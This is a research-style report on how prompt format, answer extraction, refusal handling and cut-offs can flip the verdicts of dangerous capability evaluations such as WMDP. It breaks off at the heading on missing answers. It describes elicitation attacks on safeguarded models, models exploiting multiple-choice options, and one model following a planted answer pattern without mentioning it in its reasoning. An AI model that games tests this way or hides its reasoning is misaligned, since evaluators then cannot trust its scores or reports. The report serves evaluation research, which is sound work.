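# How scoring and answer extraction can change the verdict of dangerous capability evaluations

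## How a test result becomes a dangerous capability verdict

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model has knowledge or skills that could enable severe harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. Leading AI companies have committed to running these tests regularly and cite the results to support claims about how risky a model is, according to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests. Government institutes also run them. A developer may hold back a release or restrict who can use a model because of the results.

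The model produces text or a series of actions on a computer. People then apply rules that turn this output into a number, and the number into a verdict such as "this model lacks the capability". Together, these rules are the scoring protocol. Two protocols that look reasonable can lead to opposite verdicts on the same model.

### Knowledge tests and autonomy tests

Hazardous-knowledge tests check whether a model can answer questions on subjects that would be useful to an attacker. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes a public example, WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy). The test has 3,668 multiple-choice questions with four options each: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

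The word "proxy" matters here. A public list of questions on how to build a weapon would itself be of some help to people who want one, so the writers kept to knowledge that comes before the hazardous knowledge, lies close to it or forms one component of it. (An older count of 4,157 questions still circulates, for instance in the Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark*, the announcement of the test. In April 2024 the developers dropped some cybersecurity questions for being too long and some biology questions for having too little potential for misuse, according to the project notes that Ecosyste.ms reproduces. Scores from before and after that date come from slightly different tests.)

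Autonomy tests run the model as an agent, in a loop with tools such as a code interpreter or a web browser. The model chooses each step until it finishes or runs out of budget. Evaluators give it software or research tasks, because a model that can do long stretches of skilled work unattended could also do harmful work that way. In *ResearchGym* (2026), for example, agents start from a code repository and try to make progress on an AI research problem, and the evaluators compare the outcome with human results. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) sketches a smaller task from cybersecurity. The model gets a program with a security flaw, exploits it to uncover hidden text, and submits that text as proof.

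### One response, step by step

The *WMDP* page in Inspect Evals, a public library of ready-to-run tests, includes a harmless sample question about which of four substances might make a bacterium more harmful.

The evaluator first has to choose the prompt, the text given to the model. Inspect Evals puts an instruction before the question to reply with only the word ANSWER, a colon and one letter. Li and colleagues instead used a prompt that began with a line naming the subject, followed by the question and four lettered options, and ended with "Answer:". An evaluator could also show the model some solved questions first (a few-shot prompt), or leave out the lettered list and score the model on the text of each answer (the cloze format).

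The model then produces its output. The evaluator has already decided how much the model may reason before answering, how much randomness to allow, and whether the developer's safeguards stay on. If they do, the model may refuse, so the protocol also needs a rule for refusals.

The next step is answer extraction, which means reading the final answer out of the response. Li and colleagues took whichever of A, B, C and D the language model gave the highest probability of being the next token (a word or a fragment of one). This method needs no written reply and always returns a letter. The Inspect Evals format requires a program that finds the letter in the reply. If the model does not follow the instruction, writes a sound paragraph about bacterial proteins and ends with "so I would go with the first one", a strict program finds no letter. This is an extraction failure, and the evaluator must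 decide whether to mark the question wrong, drop it from the count, ask again or have a person read the reply.

Once the evaluator has the model's answer letter, grading a WMDP answer only means checking the letter against a key. Other tests require more complex grading, and the grader can be a person, a program or another AI model. In *AgencyBench* (2026), a set of long agent tasks, scripts grade results that can be checked objectively, while an AI model grades things like the look of a game or web page. Both use rubrics, which are written lists of points to look for. So the evaluator chooses the grader and, for open-ended work, writes the rubric.

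How much credit each answer gets is a separate decision. On WMDP, a right answer scores one point and a wrong answer scores zero. Gekker and colleagues point out that a model gets the same point whether it guesses, eliminates bad options or fully understands the question. With four options, pure guessing gives 25% on average. A model that knew two thirds of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 75%.

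All-or-nothing credit can also hide ability. Gekker and colleagues give the case of a model that works through 90% of a procedure correctly but gets zero because it slips at the last step. Zero is the right score if the worry is a model acting alone, since its attack would fail, but a human attacker may get most of the help they need from the first 90%. *AgencyBench* uses an intermediate rule in which the grader gives a mark from 0 to 10 and 60% of the marks counts as a pass.

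Models often give different answers to the same prompt, so evaluators tend to run each item several times and must then combine the results. An agent that succeeds once in three tries has an average score of one third. It passes if one success is enough, but fails if the rule requires a majority or all three. *Claw-Eval* (2026), another set of agent tasks, runs each task three times and reports an average score, pass@k (the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds) and a stricter figure for success on every attempt. *AgencyBench* uses pass@k for a different quantity, the share of tasks that the agent passes within k rounds of feedback.

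The evaluator must also combine results across tasks. More than half of WMDP's questions are about cybersecurity, so a pooled score is largely a cybersecurity score. If a model scores 85% in biology, 55% in cybersecurity and 70% in chemistry, pooling all the questions gives 67% and averaging the three subjects gives 70%, but someone worried about pandemics would want to see the biology score. Inspect Evals runs the three subjects as separate tests, which avoids the problem unless someone later combines the scores. Combining results is harder for agent tasks, because a few successes on hard tasks may matter more than many on easy ones. Gekker and colleagues say that whether success on 5% of tasks makes a model dangerous depends on the threat. Some evaluators instead report a time horizon, the length of task that a model is predicted to complete half the time.

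The evaluator now has a number to compare with a capability threshold, the level at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards or other action. Gekker and colleagues say this threshold should come from a decision someone has to make, such as whether to allow a release. With that decision in mind, the evaluator works out who might do harm and how, then which capabilities would make the critical difference to them, and then the level at which such a capability becomes dangerous. The paper's example concerns software developers who work inside critical infrastructure and might turn against it. One possible threshold is a 10% success rate at writing code that spreads through the network and does damage.

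A cut-off is narrower than a threshold. It is the score on one particular test that evaluators take as a sign that a model has or has not reached the threshold. Choosing it requires judgement, and a score on one side of it can be stronger evidence than a score on the other. McCaslin and colleagues describe a hypothetical laboratory troubleshooting test with a cut-off of 60%, the score of science undergraduates. A model that scores below 60% almost certainly lacks expert skill, so the result can "rule out" the capability. A score of 60% or above is only weak evidence that the capability is present, and the evaluators go on to further tests. Developers' actual cut-offs vary in how binding they are.

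### Margins and flips

The margin is the distance between a model's score and the cut-off. A flip is a change of verdict caused by scoring the same model differently. It happens when a scoring choice moves the score towards the cut-off by more than the margin.

In an invented example, a test has 500 multiple-choice questions and a cut-off of 75%, or 375 right answers. Under a strict extraction rule, which accepts only replies in the required format, the model gets 360 right, or 72%. A lenient rule that also accepts replies naming an option in some other way adds 30 right answers, bringing the total to 390, or 78%.

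| Rule | Right answers | Score | Margin | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 360 of 500 | 72% | 3 points below | Cut-off not reached |
| Lenient | 390 of 500 | 78% | 3 points above | Cut-off reached |

The replies are identical in both rows, but the choice of scoring rule moved the score by six points. The score under the strict rule was three points below the cut-off, so the verdict flipped. Had the model scored 50% under the strict rule, the same shift would have taken it to 56% and left the verdict unchanged. The significance of a six-point shift therefore depends on how far the scores are from the cut-off.

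If the 30 extra replies do pick the correct option, the model knew those answers and should get credit for them on a test of knowledge. But lenient rules misread some replies, and may record a B for one that mentions option B only to reject it. The right verdict here depends on whether at least 15 of the 30 replies deserve their point, which a person could find out by reading them.

### Two ways to be wrong

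An evaluation can miss a capability that the model has, or report one that it lacks. Gekker and colleagues link misses to seriously risky decisions, since a dangerous model may be released without the safeguards it needs. A false alarm puts needless limits on a useful model. They add that people may stop trusting an evaluation that is too strict, and then fail to act on its results when the risk is real.

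A miss and a false alarm rarely do equal harm. A false alarm often leads to more testing, which can correct it. The effects of a miss may be permanent because, as McCaslin and colleagues observe, decisions to publish a model's weights (the numbers that make it up) are often irreversible. Let *p* be the probability that the model has the capability, *M* the harm from a miss and *F* the harm from a false alarm. Treating the model as safe has an expected harm of *pM*, and treating it as dangerous has an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*F*. Treating it as dangerous therefore has the lower expected harm whenever *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). Someone who thinks a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm should treat the model as dangerous once the probability passes 10%.

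That is a stronger argument for a low cut-off than for generous scoring. If evaluators build caution into the extraction rule, the rubric and the cut-off, it adds up, and nobody can tell afterwards how much there is. It seems cleaner to score as accurately as possible and put all the caution in the cut-off, where everyone can see it.

On WMDP, it matters whether a scoring error raises or lowers a model's score. Li and colleagues hold that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with malicious use, but that a high score does not make a model unsafe, since it may still be unable to combine what it knows into the steps of making a weapon. The test is therefore better at ruling out a danger than at confirming one. But a strict extraction rule can give a low score to a model that knew the answers, and that score is not evidence that the model lacks the knowledge.

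### Scoring, noise and elicitation

Two other things move scores and are easy to confuse with scoring choices.

Sampling noise is one source of uncertainty. A test contains only some of the questions it could have included, and a model's replies vary from run to run. With 500 questions and a score of 72%, the usual 95% interval runs from about 68% to 76%, so the invented model's position relative to the cut-off was uncertain even before considering extraction. NIST, the US standards agency, has set out a statistical approach (generalised linear mixed models) that in many cases measures this uncertainty more precisely than current techniques do. More questions and runs reduce the noise but not the gap between the strict and lenient rules, which would still be about six points with 50,000 questions if the model kept answering in the same way.

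The other is elicitation, which means drawing out a model's best performance with better prompts, tools, more attempts or extra training. Better elicitation might also raise a model's score from 72% to 78%, but it does so by getting better answers from the model, while a new extraction rule changes how the same answers are read. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, draws a similar line between generating outputs and evaluating them. The network, made up of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators always to use the same scoring criteria, rubrics and graders when they compare models. It allows prompts and settings to differ between models when the aim is to measure each model's best performance.

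Evaluators who store a model's outputs can usually tell whether scoring, noise or elicitation changed a result. If the score changes when someone rescores the same outputs, the cause is scoring. If it changes when someone repeats the run with everything held fixed, the cause is noise, which can occur even with the randomness setting at zero. If it changes because the model got a better prompt or more time, the cause is elicitation.

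The prompt is hard to classify as scoring or elicitation because it changes the outputs themselves, which rescoring cannot undo. The International Network's guidance counts prompt format as part of generation. McCaslin and colleagues list a test's answer format beside its scoring rules and treat elicitation under a separate heading. Both approaches are defensible. A workable division is to treat the test's standing format (lettered options or cloze, solved examples or none) as a scoring choice, and the tuning of a prompt to suit one model as elicitation. Similarly, giving an agent ten tries instead of one is elicitation, while deciding how to count three successes out of ten is scoring.

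## Question format and example questions in the prompt

An evaluator can test the same knowledge in several formats. In a multiple-choice test, the prompt lists lettered options and the model only has to pick one. The cloze format leaves the options out of the prompt. The evaluator measures the probability the model gives to the text of each option, adjusts for length, and takes the option with the highest result as the model's choice. An open-answer test also leaves out the options, but the model writes its own answer and a grader compares it with a reference answer.

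Developers use a mixture of question formats. The biology tests in OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) include an open-ended test on laboratory protocols, a multiple-choice set on tacit knowledge (the know-how that textbooks leave out), a virology test on which several options can be right, and 70 open questions that graders mark against a rubric. Because the formats differ, a score of 60% would mean something different on each test.

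### Picking an answer and producing one

Recognising a right answer is usually easier than coming up with it. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, measured the difference on competition mathematics, where a program can reliably check what a model writes. For each format, they calculated how well the marks agreed with whether the model could solve the problem, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Agreement was 0.26 for multiple choice, and in 85% of the disagreements the model chose the right option but could not produce the answer itself. Agreement was 0.07 for cloze and 0.97 for open answers that a second model compared with the reference. Cloze is probably less accurate for mathematics than for plain recall of facts, because it gives the model no room to work through the steps.

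There is also a gap on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. On the questions that still made sense without their options, accuracy fell by over 20% when models had to write the answer, and the models' ranking changed. But evaluators cannot simply delete the options from an existing test, because many questions then become too vague or have more than one right answer. Chandak and colleagues had to discard more than half of their questions for these reasons.

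### WMDP-Bio without the questions

Lettered options can also hint at the correct answer. On WMDP-Bio, the biology part of WMDP, someone who always chose the longest option would score 46%, well above the 25% expected from guessing. This was a problem for *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which studied whether filtering a model's training data can keep it ignorant of hazardous biology. If the models could pass the test by spotting long answers, their scores would be weak evidence of the filter's effect.

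Three other models received the answer options for all 1,273 questions without the questions themselves. Llama 3.3 70B picked the right option 54.67% of the time, Llama 4 Scout 51.38% and OLMo 2 32B 50.12%. Llama 3.3 scored highest even though its reported knowledge cutoff is December 2023, three months before WMDP came out, which counts against memorisation of the public test as the explanation.

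All three models got the same 405 questions right, which is 31.81% of the test. Three independent random guessers would all be right on only about 20. O'Brien and colleagues labelled the 405 as shortcut questions and kept the other 868 as a subset called WMDP-Bio Robust. Subtracting the 405 from each model's total leaves options-only scores of roughly 34%, 29% and 27% on the robust questions. One of the three was still some way above chance, so the subset is not entirely free of shortcuts.

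They then tested their own models, each with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained one on unfiltered text. For another, a strong filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist. A third used a weak filter, which worked the same way for most of training, but in the final stage a classifier reviewed the flagged documents and restored some of them.

| Training data | All 1,273 questions | 405 shortcut questions | 868 robust questions |
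|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.79% | 73.33% | 43.20% |
| Strong filter | 39.91% | 49.14% | 34.68% |
| Weak filter | 41.16% | 56.79% | 33.87% |

The unfiltered model scores 53% or 43% depending on which questions are counted, so with a cut-off of 50%, the choice of questions changes the verdict. The strong filter looks better on the full test and the weak filter looks better on the robust subset, but a difference of about one point on 868 questions is within the noise, so it would be fairer to call them tied.

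### Safeguards that change places

When O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, the question format changed which safeguard looked better. Circuit breaking further trains a finished model so that its internal activity is scrambled whenever it processes hazardous text. Models with circuit breaking scored slightly lower than filtered models on the robust lettered questions, which made circuit breaking look like the better safeguard, but the filtered models scored slightly lower on cloze questions.

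For the cloze version, the researchers removed 197 questions that OpenAI's o3 model flagged as dependent on seeing the options, such as those with "all of the above" as a choice. On the remaining 1,076, the unfiltered model scored 36.34%. The score fell to 24.44% with the strong filter and 26.77% with the weak filter, both about what guessing would give.

The filtered models still scored about 34% or 35% on the robust lettered questions, so their cloze scores don't show that they know nothing. Cloze may be less sensitive here, because the unfiltered model scored only 11 points above chance on it, compared with 18 on the robust questions, which left less room for the score to fall. However, when O'Brien and colleagues tampered with the filtered models' internal activity to bring out hidden knowledge, lettered scores rose and cloze scores did not. They suspect that the attack taught the models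 general tricks for multiple choice. A developer choosing one safeguard based on these results would first need to decide which format to trust, and the evidence doesn't strongly favor either.

### Two questions at once

Ivanov and Volkov (2025), in *Resurrecting saturated LLM benchmarks with adversarial encoding*, gave eight models the WMDP-Bio questions in pairs, without changing the questions themselves. Each question had its own four options, and the models had to reply with a two-digit number and no explanation. A model that knows both facts should do as well as when it sees one question at a time.

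Most models did worse when questions were paired. Accuracy per question fell by 31.6% of its original value for GPT-4o mini and by 8.5% for GPT-4o, but by less than 3% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large. (Ivanov and Volkov call these drops relative in one place and absolute in another. They must be relative, because the paper's other set of WMDP-Bio figures is smaller throughout, and a drop in percentage points is always smaller than the same drop as a share of the original score. In percentage points, GPT-4o mini lost about 23 and GPT-4o about 7.) Ivanov and Volkov scored each question separately, which matters because giving credit only when both answers were right would turn an accuracy of 85% into 72% even if the pairing did no harm.

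To test whether the layout had confused the models, Ivanov and Volkov merged each pair into a single question with 16 combined options. Scores still fell by 11% to 36%, and Mistral Large, whose score had barely changed under the original layout, lost 11%. They also fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on pairs of WMDP chemistry questions. This reduced the drop on biology pairs from 31.6% to 23.7% for GPT-4o mini and from 8.5% to 5.3% for GPT-4o. Unfamiliarity with the format therefore explains some of the loss, but more than half of it remained in both models after the training.

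Another experiment added city names as extra answer options. These should be easy to rule out, as with Kyoto in a question about which body cavity holds the pituitary gland. Increasing the number of options from four to ten still cut scores by 9% to 13%, and increasing it to 26 cut them by 11% to 17%.

The same models had done better on these questions one at a time, so missing knowledge cannot be the main reason for the drops. An evaluator who used the paired format would risk missing a dangerous capability, since an attacker can ask one question at a time. The models were from 2024 and had to answer without reasoning. Ivanov and Volkov expected smaller drops in reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

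### What example questions teach

The RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* explains that evaluators began including solved examples in prompts because a base model, which has learned only to continue text, cannot handle a question on its own.

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals* that examples can supply knowledge about an unfamiliar task or merely show what a reply should look like. On a test like WMDP, examples should mostly do the latter, because a solved question about one virus seldom contains the answer to a question about another. Su, Zhang and colleagues also review earlier research in which models benefited even from examples with irrelevant content, which is consistent with this. Examples do not always help, though. Ivanov and Volkov put four solved pairs in the prompt and found no statistically significant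 improvement for any model.

Examples can also give the answer away. For *ABCD*, Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) wrote 1,000 nonsense questions out of random words, gave each four random answers and marked one as correct. Nobody can know the answers, so accuracy should be about 25%. But the prompt began with five examples, and the researchers put the correct answer in the same position in the examples and in the question. A model could therefore answer correctly by copying the letter, and some models scored over 95%. None of the 13 open models averaged below 40%. OpenAI's gpt-oss mentioned the pattern in its reasoning, while Qwen3-8B followed it without mentioning it. When the researchers replaced the letters with identical dashes and had the models write out the chosen answer in full, several models fell close to chance. A real test varies the correct letter, which should make the effect much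 smaller, but an evaluator who picks five examples by hand could easily choose four with the same correct letter.

Even the character that separates the example questions in a prompt can change a model's score. Su and colleagues tried 30 characters on MMLU, a broad test of exam questions in 57 subjects. Scores with the best and worst characters differed by 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B. Telling the model which character to expect helped, raising Qwen2.5-7B's score by 14.2 points.

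O'Brien and colleagues used examples as an attack. They put 16 solved questions in the prompt to see whether this would draw more knowledge out of a safeguarded model. Circuit breaking resisted the attack better than filtering did. An evaluator who tested only with questions that had no examples would have missed this difference.

### Wording, option order and newer models

Rewording the instructions seems to matter less than people used to think. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with 12 versions of the prompt. On ARC-Challenge, a school science test, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% when its choice was read from the probabilities of the options. When an AI judge marked its written replies instead, the standard deviation across the 12 versions dropped from 28 points to half a point. Most of the apparent sensitivity came from how the answers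 were read. But averages can hide changes on individual questions. Human annotators checked 50 GPQA-Diamond questions, and the model earned the same mark under all 12 versions on only 52% of them.

Models can also favour certain positions in the list. In Ivanov and Volkov's work, GPT-4o mini leaned towards the first options and away from the last. On ordinary benchmarks, Nowak and colleagues used dashes and written-out answers, which cut the variance from moving the correct answer by about two-thirds, with little loss of accuracy.

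The evidence is mixed on whether larger models are less sensitive to prompt format. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, examined 50 open models and found less sensitivity in larger models, in those with instruction training, and when prompts included solved examples. But they measured how much a small edit, such as changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS", altered the influence of word combinations inside the model, which can't be converted into a change in test score. Su and colleagues found Llama-3.1-70B just as sensitive to the separator as the 8B version. GPT-4o scored 79% with "@" and 33% with "?", but its average over all 30 characters was 69%, so the question mark was an unusually bad choice.

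Scores for reasoning models vary less with the prompt. In Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, gpt-oss scored between 74% and 80% on GPQA-Diamond across several prompts and randomness settings, and repeated runs of a single set-up varied about as much. Even 2026 models are still somewhat sensitive to what surrounds the prompt. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through the programming interface and through the chat window. Accuracy was 3.4 points higher on average through the programming interface.

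*Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives WMDP-Bio scores for four models that range from 78.1% to 86.4%, each with a 95% interval of about two points either way. A half-point change from rewording would fall well within that interval. Dropping the shortcut questions lowered the score of O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model by almost ten points, which is more than the gap between the best and worst of the four models. A stronger model would probably lose less.

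### Is a higher score just better elicitation?

Newer models may be steadier about wording, but they are very good at using the options. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, compared 27 models on 15 benchmarks with and without options. Suppose a model can produce a share *F* of the answers unaided and guesses the rest from *k* options. Its lettered score *M* should then be *F* + (1 − *F*)/*k*. Raman and colleagues define exploitation, *E*, as anything above that:

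*E* = (*M* − 1/*k*) − *F*(*k* − 1)/*k*

A model that can answer 60% of the questions without seeing any options should score 70% with four options, because it should guess a quarter of the rest correctly. If it scores 80%, the excess, *E*, is 10 points. When models reasoned before seeing the options, their multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to how well they could answer without options. Large models that could see the options while reasoning scored much higher than their open answers would predict, and harder wrong options did not reliably prevent this.

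"Exploitation" is a loaded word for picking the right answer without reading the question, because doing so can take knowledge of the subject. A virologist shown four statements about an influenza enzyme might well pick the true one, or rule out the three false ones, because she knows virology. If models are doing the same, the multiple-choice format is measuring real knowledge, and an evaluator who discards the questions that can be answered from the options alone is discarding evidence of a hazard.

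The filtering results suggest that this is at least partly right. The strong filter removed text about biology, not text about how to pass exams, yet accuracy fell by 24 points on the shortcut questions, compared with 8.5 on the robust ones. The filter would probably have made less difference if the models had been going by the length or style of the options. Lack of practice with multiple choice doesn't explain the drop either. O'Brien and colleagues gave the unfiltered and weak-filter models extra training on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, and both gained about two points on the robust questions, so the gap between them stayed about the same. Still, the strong-filter model got 49% on the shortcut questions and only 35% on the robust ones. Some of that difference may come from leftover knowledge of easier facts, and some probably comes from test-taking skill.

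*BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, offers a way to tell whether a model that picks the right option without seeing the question is using knowledge or a trick. The model sees only the options, picks one, and guesses the missing question. A second model then judges whether the guess matches the real question, or is close enough that someone who could answer one could probably answer the other. If the model picked the right option, a good guess suggests knowledge, while a trick is more likely if the guess is unrelated.

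Lettered options make WMDP's questions easier. This matters little to an evaluator who uses the benchmark to rule a capability out, but it makes a high score harder to interpret. People who want help with a weapon do not usually have a list of four answers that includes the right one, so the sensible next step is to ask as many of the same questions as possible in open form and see how much the score drops.

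## Extracting the answer and scoring refusals

The model's choice on a multiple-choice question is easy to read when the evaluator only compares the probabilities of the four answer letters. But models now usually reason in writing first, and the choice can appear anywhere in a long reply, sometimes in mathematical notation or as the words of an option without its letter. The evaluator needs a rule for finding the choice and another for replies that contain no answer, including refusals.

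### One reply, five readings

Suppose a question asks which vitamin prevents scurvy, with options A (vitamin D), B (vitamin C), C (vitamin A) and D (vitamin K). The right answer is B. The model writes, "Scurvy comes from a lack of the vitamin in citrus fruit, so I would go with B. Night blindness would point to (C). Rickets, by contrast, comes from too little vitamin D."

Comparing letter probabilities does not use this reply. Without the chance to reason, the model might assign 38% probability to A and 35% to B as the next token after "Answer:", so the result is A.

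Strict pattern matching searches the reply for fixed wording, such as "Answer:" followed by a letter. This reply contains none, so extraction fails. Flexible matching accepts looser forms, and one common version takes the last letter in brackets, which here is C. A third rule takes the last standalone capital from A to D, which here is the D in "vitamin D".

An AI extractor is a second model that receives the question, the options and the reply, and names the option the first model chose. It should return B.

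| Method | What it picks up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Letter probabilities | The likeliest letter after "Answer:" | A (wrong) |
| Strict pattern | Nothing | No answer |
| Flexible pattern | "(C)" | C (wrong) |
| Last-mentioned letter | "vitamin D" | D (wrong) |
| AI extractor | "I would go with B" | B (right) |

This example is contrived, but *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) shows a real reply from the open model Qwen3-32B that causes similar trouble. A strict pattern matched nothing in it. A broader pattern matched an answer in the middle of the reasoning and missed the conclusion. The last-letter rule returned a C that was a unit of measurement. Only the bracketed-letter rule, which failed on the scurvy reply, worked.

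### How well the rules agree with human readers

Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, compared extraction methods with human readings of the same replies. They gave eight open models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the 5,700 questions of MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the MMLU exam. They used four prompts: a plain question, a request to reason first, a demand for the exact format "Answer: [label]", and a prompt with solved examples. Four PhD students then read 1,000 of the replies, 250 for each prompt, without seeing the correct answers or the models' names. They recorded the letter each reply gave as its answer, or that it had no valid answer.

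The pattern method tried 18 patterns in turn and took the first match. The AI extractor was xFinder, an 8-billion-parameter model trained only to extract answers.

| Prompt | Letter probabilities | Patterns | AI extractor | Between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 74.7 | 90.7 | 95.8 | 98.2 |
| Reasoning first | not usable | 84.3 | 89.7 | 97.0 |
| Exact format | 94.1 | 97.9 | 98.4 | 98.7 |
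| Solved examples | 90.4 | 97.3 | 97.3 | 100.0 |

The first three columns of figures show agreement with the human readers, and the last shows how well the readers agreed with each other. All values are Cohen's kappa multiplied by 100. Kappa is (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the share of replies on which two readings agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. With four equally common letters, *p*ₑ is about 0.25, so the score of 84.3 for patterns on reasoned replies means that the patterns matched the human readers on roughly 88% of those replies.

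These errors were enough to hide the benefit of reasoning. With the patterns, the eight models averaged 57.6% when they reasoned first and 57.7% when they had to give the answer in the exact format. With the AI extractor, the same replies averaged 60.3% and 58.0%. The patterns had found no answer in 8.2% of the reasoned replies, compared with 0.6% of the formatted ones. Scores for some models changed more than the average, such as Llama-2-7B, whose reasoned replies scored 37.7% with the patterns and 43.7% with the extractor.

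Finding a letter in a reply does not guarantee that it is the model's answer. The human readers found no valid answer in 58 of the 1,000 replies. Of these, 23 contradicted themselves, 15 reached the length limit, 12 did not engage with the options, 6 declined to answer, and 2 attached the wrong letter to an option's words. Among reasoned replies, the readers found no valid answer in 11.6%, but the patterns found no letter in only 8.2%, so the patterns were probably returning letters for some replies that had no clear answer.

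In one reply, the model explained that most Venus figurines come from Europe, then answered Africa. An examiner could fairly give that no marks. Scoring such a reply is harder on a hazardous-knowledge test, because anyone who read it would have seen the correct fact.

The AI extractor, xFinder, rarely detected contradictions. Molfese and colleagues prepared 1,000 replies in which the reasoning supported one option and the conclusion named another, and xFinder flagged only 1.9% of them as having no valid answer. It also often solved the question itself. When the text listed the options and described one as plainly correct without identifying it, xFinder should have returned no answer, but it returned a letter 59% of the time, and 68% of those letters were right. In a dangerous capability evaluation, an extractor that did this could make a reply with no answer look like evidence of hazardous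 knowledge.

### Reasoning models

Jo and colleagues compared five extraction rules on five open reasoning models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, counting every extraction failure as a wrong answer. Four rules extracted answers from replies to the standard prompt. The fifth also changed the prompt to request the choice in a set format, so its results reflect a change in the model's output as well as in the extraction method.

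The table shows the results for three of the models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with more options per question. (R1-Llama-8B is a Llama model that DeepSeek trained to reason.)

| Rule | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B | R1-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict pattern | 15.3% | 15.7% | 6.8% |
| Last bracketed letter | 47.2% | 47.1% | 38.0% |
| Set format requested in prompt | 52.6% | 45.8% | 38.7% |
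| Last standalone letter | 66.8% | 62.0% | 42.2% |
| Broad pattern | 68.4% | 64.2% | 37.6% |

Qwen3-32B's score ranges from 15.3% to 68.4%, but this 53-point spread overstates the practical danger. Jo and colleagues had tuned their rules for the original MMLU, which has four options, and this probably made them worse on MMLU-Pro. An evaluator who saw a capable model score 15% would also suspect a fault and look at the replies. Smaller errors are easier to miss. The last-letter rule gave 66.8%, the broad pattern 68.4%, and the rule built into a widely used testing toolkit 72.1%. All three scores look believable, but only the last exceeds a 70% cut-off.

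The choice of rule also changed how the models ranked. On the original MMLU, the strict pattern put Qwen3-8B ahead of Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, while the broad pattern put Qwen3-14B first.

Jo and colleagues propose a different method called Answer Regeneration. They give the model its own reasoning back, add "Answer:", and compare the probabilities of the letters that could come next. With this method, Qwen3-32B scored 77.0% on MMLU-Pro and 87.1% on MMLU, where the best of the five rules gave 82.1%. The researchers also read 300 replies on which regeneration and the rules disagreed, and regeneration matched their reading far more often than the rules did.

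Some of the gain may not come from more accurate extraction, though. Between 3% and 7% of the models' outputs broke off before the reasoning had finished, and regeneration produces an answer even when the text contains none, which is closer to elicitation than to extraction. R1-Llama-8B also scored 68.8% on MMLU when it completed its own answers and 72.5% when Qwen3-8B completed them, so the higher score may partly reflect Qwen3-8B's knowledge. Jo and colleagues recommend using the tested model for both steps.

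### When a rule finds an answer and still gets it wrong

*BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) measured extraction failures in 36 open models, from 135 million to 70 billion parameters. Each model could reason first but had to finish with "Final answer:" and its choice. On MMLU, the failure rate ranged from 0.0% for Phi-4 14B to 97.6% for SmolLM2 135M, the smallest model. EuroLLM 1.7B failed on 94.1% of the questions. Those two were outliers, and 28 of the 36 models failed on fewer than 3%.

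Larger models generally followed the format better, but the task mattered too. OLMo-3 32B had a failure rate of 1.6% on MMLU and 51.1% on GPQA's graduate-level science questions. Llama-3 70B's rate was 0.9% on MMLU and 92.1% on MATH, a set of competition problems. The limit of 2,048 tokens per reply may explain part of the difference, because harder questions tend to need longer reasoning. An evaluator who checks extraction on easy questions can't assume it will work on hard ones.

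Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues also separated failures to find an answer from failures to match it with the key. They judged correctness by the verdicts of a large AI model, which agreed with human readers on 97.5% of 3,212 judgements. On MMLU, the pattern found an answer in 99.9% of Qwen3-32B's replies, yet the resulting score was 27.9 points too low. The pattern captured everything after "Final answer:", and the marking program required an exact match with the key, so Qwen3-32B probably lost points by writing the option's words after the letter. The pattern also failed to find an answer in 0.1% of Gemma-3 27B's replies, but that model's score was off by only 0.3 points.

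A low extraction failure rate is therefore weak evidence that the score is right. For the same reason, the popular fix of using patterns first and a model only when they find nothing has limited benefit. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained a small classifier to decide whether a reply matched the reference answer. On multiple-choice tests, patterns alone marked replies correctly 88.8% of the time, and the classifier alone 97.7%. Using the classifier only when the patterns found nothing gave just 90.5%, because most of the errors were in replies where the patterns had found something.

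Evaluators can avoid much of this by forbidding the model to write anything except its answer, but then it can't reason first. The 36 models averaged 62.0% on MMLU when they could reason before the final line and 59.4% when they could write only that line. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they averaged 73.6% and 43.1%. Scoring the most probable answer instead of a written reply gave 39.9% on MMLU. An evaluator who wants to rule out a capability should be wary of making extraction easier in ways that lower the model's performance.

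### What to do with missing answers

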